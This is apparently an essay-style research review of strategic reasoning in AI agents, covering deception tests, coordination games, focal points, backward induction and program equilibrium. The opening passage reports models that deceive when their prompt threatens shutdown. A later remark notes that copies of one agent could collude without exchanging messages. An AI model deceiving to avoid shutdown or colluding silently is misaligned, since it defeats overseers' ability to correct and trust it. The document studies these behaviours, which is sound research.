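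The clearest recent figures come from *Lying to Win* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Qwen in games with different incentives. None of them deceived when the prompt contained no threat, and talk of winning and losing wasn't enough to change this. When the prompt threatened the model with shutdown, Qwen deceived in 42 percent of cases and Gemini in 27 percent, while GPT-4o still never did. (These models are well behind the best ones of December 2026.)

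The threat gave the models a new reason to deceive without making the game harder or easier to reason about. The jump from 0 to 42 percent therefore shows that Qwen's behaviour depends on the stakes in its prompt, but it is only weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning Qwen used to deceive. The prompt may have evoked common stories about machines that lie to avoid shutdown. *Lying to Win* attributes GPT-4o's score of 0 to strong internal alignment, but a model that failed to see how deception could help would also score 0.

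A model under such a threat may also be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a prompt designed to make a model deceive may lead it to play a deceptive character without intending to make anyone believe something false. The researchers asked several models how plausible they found the prompts in MASK, a collection that other work uses to test for deception. Larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. If a model doesn't believe the threat, its false statements are weak evidence that it planned to change anyone's beliefs.

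*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) draws on 1,855 games played by seven leading models of the time. One was a signalling game, in which a player's action can reveal or hide private information, and the researchers solved it exactly to compare the models' play with equilibrium. They warn that a model can score highly on reasoning about other minds by using surface rules of thumb, and report that prompt wording was one of the main problems for measurement. Their definition of such reasoning requires only that a model behave as if it keeps and updates beliefs about others, so a model with a well-learned habit could meet it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena with four kinds of game, is meant to improve on fixed-story tests by making players respond to each other over many turns. Memorised answers are less likely to succeed there, but a general habit such as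 accusing someone else could still work.

The detection method from the ultimatum game is hard to transfer to these settings. Alon and colleagues suggest comparing a language model's output with what is expected in context, and blocking users who use the model to manipulate. But the receiver in their game had a complete list of three simple senders and could simulate each one any number of times. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an honest conversation can go, so the method would also flag honest but unusual speakers.

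The wartime example suggests a better test of whether a model reasons about its victim. Researchers could rename the places, change the payoffs and describe what the opposing commander thinks of the sender. A lie will mislead a commander who thinks the sender is honest, but the truth will mislead one who is sure the sender is lying. A model that lies to both is probably following a habit. To tell the second commander the truth, it has to work out that he expects a lie and will therefore defend the other place, so it should attack where it said it would.

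## Coordination without communication

Agents that want the same outcome have no reason to exploit or deceive each other, but they can still fail to coordinate if they cannot talk. They may need to choose the same thing, such as the folder where both will look for results, or different things, such as which half of a job each will do. How deeply they reason can decide whether they split the job correctly, but it hardly affects whether they choose the same folder.

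### Choosing differently and choosing alike

Suppose the options are A and B, and an agent that doesn't think about its partner picks A. Call this order 0. An order-1 agent expects A, so if the two must choose differently, it picks B. An order-2 agent expects B and picks A, an order-3 agent picks B, and so on. (Orders and levels coincide here, with A as the level-0 anchor.)

choice at order k = A if k is even, B if k is odd

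Two agents therefore succeed when one has an odd order and the other an even one. Two order-1 agents fail, and so do two order-10 agents. The outcome stays the same if both agents reason one step further, but reverses if only one does.

If the agents must instead choose the same option, the order-1 agent expects A and picks A. The order-2 agent therefore also expects A and picks it, as does every higher-order agent. Every pair succeeds, so the odd-even problem does not arise.

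This depends on a shared starting point. Suppose Ann thinks a partner who doesn't reason would pick A, and Bob thinks such a partner would pick B. Because their starting assumptions differ, Ann picks A and Bob picks B however deeply they reason about each other, and they never match.

Choosing alike and choosing differently are similar tasks, because renaming one agent's options turns one task into the other. Two cars that meet on a narrow road must take different sides of it, but if each driver thinks in terms of "my left" and "my right", they have to make the same choice. The convention of keeping left works because it lets the drivers avoid each other by choosing alike.

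### Language model agents that must differ

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents pick A or B in each of 15 rounds. Each agent earned 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched. In the simplest version, each agent saw only its partner's last choice, and the game started just after both had chosen the same option.

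The agents run on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and a program fixes their depth. An order-0 agent picks the best answer to its partner's last choice. An order-1 agent first predicts what an order-0 partner would do, and an order-2 agent predicts an order-1 partner. (Order n corresponds to level n + 1 here, if a level-0 player repeats its last choice.)

Suppose two agents need to choose different options, but both have just chosen A. An order-0 agent assumes its partner will stay at A, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If both switch or both stay, they clash again and reason the same way in the next round. If one switches and the other stays, they succeed and have no reason to change.

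The table averages over which agent had which role. In the navigation tasks, two agents cross a small grid without blocking each other, and in Overcooked they cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. For these tasks, the figures are the number of steps taken, so lower is better. A failed run counts as 30 steps in navigation and 100 in Overcooked.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice seen | Points, counts of past choices seen | Navigation 1 | Navigation 2 | Overcooked |
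|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

The odd-even pairs got the maximum of 75 points in both versions of the choice game. The other pairs scored far below 37.5, the average for agents that toss a coin every round instead of reasoning.

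Mu and colleagues conclude that an agent coordinates best with a partner exactly one order above or below it. The derivation suggests a broader rule for games with two options, that any odd-order agent should coordinate well with any even-order agent. For example, an order-0 agent should succeed with an order-3 agent, even though the order-3 agent wrongly assumes its partner is order 2. Their agents stop at order 2, where every odd-even pair is also one order apart, so both rules predict the same results in their experiment.

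The effect weakened in a game with three options, where any two different choices succeed. Pairs that had scored 0 now scored between 41 and 66, while one version of the order-1 and order-2 pair fell to 46.5, below the 50 that random choices would earn. This test also used more random model output, so the extra option may not be the only cause.

### An agent that adapts to its partner

If success depends on the partner's order, an agent can try to infer that order. The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues built keeps three models of its partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2. Each round, every model predicts the partner's choice, and the agent counts each model's mistakes. One version of the agent always uses the model with the fewest mistakes. The other picks a model at random but favours those with fewer mistakes, because each mistake cuts a model's weight to about 37 percent of what it was.

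Both versions did well with partners of fixed order, averaging 70 to 75 points in the choice game. They finished the first navigation task in 6 to 8 steps and the second in 7 to 11. Against an order-1 partner, the version that relies on the best record scored exactly 70, which corresponds to one lost round. It evidently starts by assuming order 0 and corrects itself after the first clash.

When two copies of that version met, they scored 0. Each assumes the other is order 0, so both stay and clash. Each then concludes the other is order 1, so both switch and clash again. Two copies of the version that picks at random averaged 68 points when they saw only the last choice, because they eventually made different guesses.

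A much simpler rule does about as well in this game. The agent tosses a coin after every clash and, once the choices differ, repeats its last one. Two agents using this rule lose one round on average and score about 70, and the same is true when one such agent is paired with a partner of order 0, 1 or 2. Working out the partner's order therefore gains at most one round on average over a rule that doesn't model the partner.

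In Overcooked, which has no such simple rule, Mu and colleagues paired each type of agent with a range of others. The two adaptive versions took 48 and 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents. But an ordinary agent trained by trial and error also took 49 steps, so the advantage comes from flexibility and may have little to do with tracking depth.

### Focal points

When agents must choose the same option, they need a shared idea of which one to pick. They can pick one that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If two people win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, matching on any number is an equally good equilibrium. Random choices would match 1 percent of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

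Economists disagree about how people coordinate without communicating. According to the level-k explanation, a level-0 player picks whatever she likes or notices first. A level-1 player guesses what that will be and picks it, and higher levels do the same. According to the theory of team reasoning, each player instead works out which rule would be best if both followed it, then follows that rule without first predicting what the other player will do.

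The theories can lead to different choices. Suppose the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A level-k player might choose Florida because most people would pick it for themselves. A team reasoner might choose Ontario because, although few people would pick it on a whim, both players can identify it as the only option outside the United States.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory. Participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered questions of this kind under three instructions: pick any option, guess what someone else picked, or try to match a partner. If people match by predicting each other's whims, as cognitive hierarchy theory holds, their matching answers should resemble their guesses. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other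 supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, later gave the same questions to more than 20 language models. They measured agreement by the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, this coordination index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

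Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a score of about 1 when players choose at random. With five options, the score is 5 when all players agree. If eight of ten players choose one option and two choose another, the index is 58/90, or 0.64, and the score is 3.2. The table shows average scores for people and for two families of models from 2024.

| City and instruction | People | Llama 70B models | Qwen 72B models |
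|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People in Amsterdam agreed far more when matching than when guessing, which fits team reasoning. They also moved towards options that lacked something all the others had. In Nottingham, people agreed about as often in both tasks, as the level-k explanation predicts. Most chose Florida both when guessing and when matching. The same person may use either method, depending on the options.

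Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested a simple form of the level-k explanation, in which people respond to a partner who chooses at random. If matching on one option pays 10 and matching on another pays 1, such a player picks the first, but so does a team reasoner. Bardsley and Ule therefore used games in which the two theories predict different choices, and the results did not fit a best response to random choices. This counts against level-k models that start from a player who chooses at random, but not against those that start from a player who picks whatever stands out.

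Depth of reasoning matters little in either theory. Under level-k, one step is enough to find the answer and later steps repeat it, while team reasoning doesn't use a chain of predictions.

### What stands out to a language model

Aharon and colleagues conclude that language models often match or beat people at coordinating without communication. But the models scored nearly as high when they were asked only to pick an answer, not to match a partner. The instruction to match raised people's scores by 0.7 in Amsterdam and 1.0 in Nottingham, but raised scores for the two model families by only 0.15 to 0.3. Much of the models' success seems to come from giving similar answers whether or not they have a partner.

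This also explains why models from one family coordinate better than a mixture of models, since similar training gives them similar habits. In Nottingham, mixed groups of models did clearly worse than people at guessing and matching. Aharon and colleagues write that people also did better there than groups of models from one family, but in the table, the Llama models average slightly higher than people at guessing and lead by more at matching.

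The models did worst where people rely on a shared sense of what others like. Most people trying to match chose "win money" from a list of prizes and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose "win chocolate" and scored 2.71. From a list of five times of the week, people chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers.

Among the five places, the models usually chose whichever was listed first. That is a reasonable focal point for partners who see the same list, but the researchers shuffled the options into three different orders without saying so in the prompt.

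More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and the higher settings sometimes lowered the score. The larger model often wrote long explanations and then chose the first option regardless. In one list of years, all were close together except 2000. When the larger model was told that it and its partner were from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Other models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number in the list. A long search can find something special about almost any option, so two partners who search separately may settle on different ones.

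(The effort setting controls how much a model reasons in total, not how many steps it takes about its partner. The result shows that longer thought didn't help, and says less about nested beliefs.)

A prompt about the partner's culture helped more, and the models then chose Saturday night almost every time and scored over 4.6 out of 5. It didn't help with the list of places, but a prompt to choose the most distinctive option did. The models then picked Ontario and scored 2.86 when matching, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a person paired with one of these models would usually not have matched it.

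Members of each group can therefore agree closely with one another but still fail to match the other group. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the matching score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced these differences to 0.09 and 0.49.

In another game, the players' interests partly conflict. Two players sit on a board scattered with discs of different values, and each privately assigns every disc to one of them. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value. If not, both lose 20 percent of that value. An obvious solution is to give each disc to the nearest player. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player who follows that rule, and again more reasoning didn't reliably raise the payoffs. Using a larger model mainly helped the human partner, whose average payoff rose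 from 18.8 with the 20B model to 32.0 with the 120B one. The model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5.

### Filling a market without a plan

Coordinating on different choices is harder in a large group. In the market entry game, for example, firms choose whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Camerer and colleagues report that in experiments the number who enter is close to the number there is room for, even when people play only once and can't learn from earlier rounds. Crawford and colleagues call this "Kahneman's entry magic", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

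A mix of reasoning depths can produce this result. In the level-k model, successive levels alternate between entering and staying out, so the predicted share of entrants depends only on whether there is room for more or less than half of the firms. In the cognitive hierarchy model, firms that reason more deeply enter if the lower levels leave room. The table compares the two models when tau is 1.5 and level-0 firms toss a coin.

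| Room for | Entry under level-k | Entry under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 11% |
| 30% | 41% | 36% |
| 40% | 41% | 41% |
| 60% | 59% | 59% |
| 70% | 59% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 89% |

Firms can do badly even when entry is close to the market's capacity. If the market has room for 30 percent of them and 36 percent enter, every entrant is left with nothing. This close match between entry and capacity may also be limited to the laboratory, since *No Magic for Market Entry in the Field* reports that it is absent from taxi markets.

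The mix of reasoning levels among the firms matters more than how deeply they reason. If all the firms were at the same level above 0, they would all enter or all stay out. Companies that left this decision to copies of one AI agent could have the same problem unless the copies randomized or had different information. The similarity that helps models from one family find the same folder could also make them crowd into the same market.

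### A single message

One short message can replace a lot of guessing. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010), Ellingsen and Östling add messages to the level-k model. They assume that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying, so a level-0 sender is honest and a level-1 receiver believes the message.

Suppose two players each choose "high" or "low". If they choose differently, the one who chose high gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same, both get 0. Without messages, a level-1 player expects a random partner and chooses high, a level-2 player chooses low, and the choices again alternate by level. If one player can announce a choice, every sender above level 0 announces high and plays it, and every receiver above level 0 responds with low. Players above level 0 then no longer need one odd and one even level to coordinate, because they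 now have different roles.

In the stag hunt, messages help only when there is some depth of reasoning. In one version, each player gets 9 if both take the risky action and 7 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. Without messages, every level above 0 plays safe, because against a random partner the risky action earns 4.5 on average and the safe one earns 7.5. A level-1 sender still plays safe and says so. But a level-2 sender knows that a level-1 receiver will believe its message, so it announces the risky action and takes it. Two players who reason at least two steps therefore get 9 each, and further steps don't increase their payoffs.

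The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such a message proves little, since a sender who plans to play safe also gains if the receiver takes the risk. In the level-k model the message still works, because the receiver thinks an unexpected promise must come from an honest level-0 sender. That belief is usually wrong, but it leads to the best outcome.

More communication doesn't always help. If two level-1 players send messages at the same time, each announces a random action and then follows the other's announcement. Half the time the announcements differ, so the players swap actions and their actions differ too. Messages can also lower payoffs in games where both players do fairly well by choosing the same cautious action, because a message pushes them towards an outcome that favours one of them.

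All this depends on the small preference for honesty, without which messages have no effect in the model. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018) tested one-way messages in eight games and found that people used them to deceive as well as to coordinate. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy together explained many of the results, but neither explained the behavior of the more sophisticated senders well.

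### When another step is worth taking

Agents that must make the same choice usually need only one step of reasoning about what their partner will find obvious. Shared habits matter more than further steps. A developer can supply such a habit in advance, for example by naming a default folder. The same habits might let agents collude without exchanging a message.

When agents must choose different actions, another step of reasoning about the partner helps only if the agent knows how its partner reasons. Otherwise, it is as likely to break a working arrangement as to repair a failed one. Two copies of one model are in the worst position, because both reach the same conclusions. Numbering the copies and giving the first half of the job to agent 1 solves the problem however many steps they reason, as long as each copy knows its own number. In tasks where agents must choose the same action, being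 copies is an advantage, and an agent that knows it has a copy can reason directly from that fact.

Deeper modelling clearly helps in the stag hunt with messages, but two steps are enough, because the second lets a sender see that the receiver will trust it. Some kinds of joint action seem to require far more steps, because each agent will act only if it is certain that the other is certain, and so on without end.

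## Conclusions that need unlimited depth, and finite ways to reach them

Two generals win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses badly, so each wants to be sure the other will attack before moving. In a game Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, no finite number of messages can make ideal reasoners sure enough to attack. Generals who stop reasoning after a few steps may attack and win.

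### The electronic mail game

*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) uses a version in which the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2, whatever the other general does. Against a weak enemy, each general gains 1 if both attack, but a lone attacker loses 2. A general who doesn't attack always gets 0. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore worthwhile only if the other general is more than two-thirds likely to attack.

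Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically replies. Her computer confirms the reply, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of going missing, which ends the exchange. The generals then decide, each knowing only how many messages their own computer sent.

1. If the first general's computer sent nothing, she knows the enemy is strong and stays put.
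2. If the second general received nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first email went missing. A strong enemy is much more likely, so he stays put.
3. Suppose the first general's computer sent one message and got no reply. Either the message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the second general stays put, by step 2. The chance that he attacks is below one half, so she stays put too.
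4. If the second general received one message and then heard nothing, he is in the same position with respect to her. He stays put, and the argument continues in the same way for any number of messages.

If 1 percent of messages go missing, the exchange runs to about 100 messages on average. Each general then usually knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, yet neither attacks. If the weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the game as proof that almost common knowledge can lead to a completely different prediction. (Rubinstein's original payoffs also allowed an equilibrium in which both always attack. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) notes that a penalty for jointly attacking a strong enemy removes it.)

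### How shallower generals coordinate

Strzalecki assumes that level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 first general attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and a level-1 second general attacks once he has received a message. In the level-k model, the first general attacks if her computer has sent more than k/2 messages, and the second attacks if his has sent more than (k − 1)/2. At level 10, the first general's computer must have sent at least six messages and the second's at least five. A general at any given level will attack after enough messages, but the number needed rises without limit as the level increases.

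In the cognitive hierarchy there is such a number, and it can be very small. Suppose tau is 1.5, emails rarely go missing, and a level-2 first general has sent one message and heard nothing. There is about a 50 percent chance that it arrived, in which case the second general attacks whether he is at level 0 or level 1. If it went missing, he attacks only if he is at level 0, which she thinks is 40 percent likely. That makes the total chance of his attacking 70 percent, just above the two thirds she needs, so she attacks. A level-3 first general thinks he is at level 0 with a probability of only 27.6 percent, so she gets a total of 64 percent and waits for a reply.

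At each higher level, the second general attacks after receiving one message and the first general attacks after receiving one reply, so two emails are enough for both to attack, however deeply they reason.

Whether the generals can coordinate an attack depends heavily on how level-0 generals behave. If they toss a coin, as many models assume, a level-1 general expects an attack only half the time and stays put, and so do generals at every higher level. For coordination to work, level-0 generals must attack with a probability above two thirds, though they may first wait for any fixed number of messages. Deep reasoners must also give enough weight to players well below their own level, which the level-k model rules out.

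Strzalecki proves that the result still holds when some generals reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the total and know how many of them there are. Even these generals attack after enough messages, because most of the others will. An AI agent with unlimited capacity could therefore coordinate in this setting if it expected enough of its counterparts to act after finitely many messages.

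People behave much as this account predicts at first. In an experiment that Camerer described in 2003, more people attacked as the number of messages rose, and in the early repetitions nobody who had seen six or more stayed put. But as they repeated the game with new partners, they waited for more and more messages, until the number they wanted exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed. Perhaps they learned that others were waiting longer, or perhaps they had time to think further themselves. Either way, experience moved them towards the ideal reasoners' failure. (The cap on messages also makes this a slightly different game, and Strzalecki mentions similar coordination games in which people behaved differently.)

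Generals who agree that some finite number of messages is enough must still agree on the number. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) raises the problem of how a player could be certain that her partner uses the same cutoff.

### Games with a known end

Backward induction means solving a game by starting at its last move. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue, and the total payoff grows each time they continue. Here is a version with six moves.

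| Move | Who can end the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Ann | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | Bob | 5 | 7 |
| Nobody ends it | | 8 | 6 |

At move 6, Bob does better by ending the game, which gets him 7 instead of 6. Ann foresees this at move 5, so she ends it there and gets 6 instead of 5. Bob foresees that at move 4, and so on back to move 1, where Ann ends the game and gets 2.

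Suppose a level-0 player always continues. A level-1 Bob ends the game at move 6, a level-2 Ann at move 5, a level-3 Bob at move 4, and only a level-6 Ann ends it at once. The full argument takes one step per move, so a game of a hundred moves needs a hundred steps. When two level-2 players meet, the game lasts until move 5 and they get 6 and 4, whereas perfect reasoners would get 2 and 0.

The prisoner's dilemma works the same way if the players know how many rounds there will be. Suppose that in each of ten rounds two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. In the last round nobody can punish a defection, so both defect. Round 9 then can't affect round 10, so both defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the start. If a level-0 player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move (tit for tat), a level-k player defects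 in the last k rounds. Two level-2 players earn 26 points each, while two players who reason all the way back to round 1 earn 10 each.

People have failed to follow this argument since the game was new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 and found that neither tutored nor untutored players behaved as backward induction predicts.

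### The last round in tests of language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with prompts that stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
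| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99–100% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in round 9. Affonso concludes that it had learned the logic of a finite game more completely than its overall cooperation suggests. But defecting in the last round requires no reasoning about the other player, because defection then yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Deeper reasoning would lead to earlier defection, and Gemini's began one round from the end.

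There was also little reason for it to begin earlier. The Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro models in the table played only against scripted opponents such as tit for tat, and the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano defected as often as a player who carries backward induction back to the first round, but a model that treats every round as a separate game and never thinks about its opponent would do the same.

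The Claude figures are also hard to attribute to the approaching end of the game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Much of its decline in cooperation over the ten rounds may therefore be retaliation against opponents scripted to defect. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction here.

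Teo found no last-round defection in the public goods game, even after telling the models which round was the last. Qwen 2.5 32B kept contributing its usual amount in that round at all but one of the randomness settings. It did respond to whether the game had a fixed end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when there was none. Teo says that Affonso's models do defect in the last round, and attributes the difference to their greater size.

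Size can't be the whole explanation, because the large Claude models kept cooperating too. In Affonso's data, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did. The two studies also used different opponents and mostly different games, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Neither study provides much evidence about how many steps of backward induction a model can carry out.

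### Solving for equilibrium directly

A computer can apply backward induction to a million moves with a short loop that starts at the end and stores the best choice at each move. It doesn't have to hold a million nested beliefs. The same is true of many games without a last move. In the two-thirds guessing game, if everybody chooses the same number x and that number is also the target, then

x = (2/3)x,

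so x = 0. One line of algebra replaces the endless chain of 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on.

Randomized equilibria can be just as quick to find. In the wartime game, suppose the Germans defend Calais with probability q. The Allies expect 2 − 3q from attacking Calais and 2q − 1 from attacking Normandy. They are willing to randomize only if these payoffs are equal, which gives q = 0.6 without anyone having to work out what the Germans think the Allies think.

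So an agent of limited depth can still play an equilibrium strategy, but whether that is wise depends on what the others will do. The method also doesn't determine which equilibrium to play when there are several, and in the email game it leads directly to the conclusion that neither general attacks.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players who can make their actions depend on how the other player decides can reach outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. People can rarely do this, but programs can. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) considers a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets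 0.

One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. The program only compares two texts, so it takes no steps of reasoning about its opponent.

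Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to hurt her. The outcome can be lopsided. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, giving payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would respond to any change in the first program by always defecting.

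Comparing programs' texts is a fragile way to secure cooperation. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space is enough to make two programs that rely on it defect against each other. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed a more robust program. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

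It is not obvious what this program does when it meets its copy. Each seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes the regress. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".
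2. If the statement had a proof, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This follows from the program's code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a high enough length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies this cooperation in the proof checker Lean.

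The order in which a program considers the possibilities affects the outcome. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of it prove that they will defect, and do so, even though the rule looks more generous. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when this generous program meets the stricter one, the stricter one defects and gets 4, while the generous one cooperates and gets 0.

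### Simulation that always ends

A program could try to predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's program. If both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever chooses a move. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by adding one line that makes the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

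Suppose two such programs meet. Let E be the average number of programs in a chain of simulations, counting the one that starts it. That first program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another program in exactly the same position. So

E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, which gives E = 1/ε.

With ε at 5 percent, a chain contains 20 programs on average, 19 of them simulations. The chance that it contains more than n programs is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to about 1 percent at n = 90. The depth has no fixed limit, but the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and each program above it copies the one below. Both players therefore cooperate every time, even if ε is tiny.

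Cooperation is stable if no other program would earn more against this one. Suppose a different program cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

With Oesterheld's payoffs, a player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. The new program therefore earns

1 + 3q − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with p, so the new program does best by cooperating every time, which earns 3. A program that always defects earns 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 when ε is 5 percent. At 2/3 every choice earns 3, and above that, defecting earns more. A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes the simulations longer.

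Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies what the opponent did in the previous round, except that all the earlier rounds are simulated. The program also cooperates with the proof-seeking program, although the two work in completely different ways. Neither cooperates with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

With three players, the method may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε at 5 percent that is 1.9, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a shared list of random numbers. Each program first draws its depth from the list, then passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they always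 start at a smaller depth. With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues prove that without them, no method based on simulation can sustain all of those outcomes.

### Reasoning from being a copy

An agent that knows it faces an exact copy of itself may not need to read any code. In the 1980s, the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two equally rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Both should therefore cooperate, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. He called this superrationality. Each player only needs to know that the other reasons the same way, and doesn't have to work through a chain of mutual predictions.

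The main objection is that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Whatever the copy chooses, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. On this view, a cooperator treats her choice as controlling the copy's, when it is only evidence of what the copy chooses. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent should take such evidence into account.

The argument also weakens if the two agents don't always make the same choice. Suppose they match with probability m. An agent that accepts Hofstadter's reasoning expects 3m from cooperating and m + 4(1 − m) from defecting, so cooperating is better only if m is above 2/3. Two agents running on the same model could match less often than that if their instructions differ or their output is random enough.

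Program equilibrium avoids the objection because each program reads the other's code. Submitting a different program changes what the other program does, so no player has to treat a choice as evidence of what the other will do. The objection also doesn't apply to copies that want to match each other, as when they all choose 0 in the guessing game or look for the same folder, because none of them gains by deviating.

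### Language models that write the programs

Language models can write code, so researchers can now observe what happens when models submit programs to such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategies written as code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments removed and class names replaced, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. This tests whether a model can trace a program's behaviour against a fixed opponent, which is easier than predicting a program that is predicting the model.

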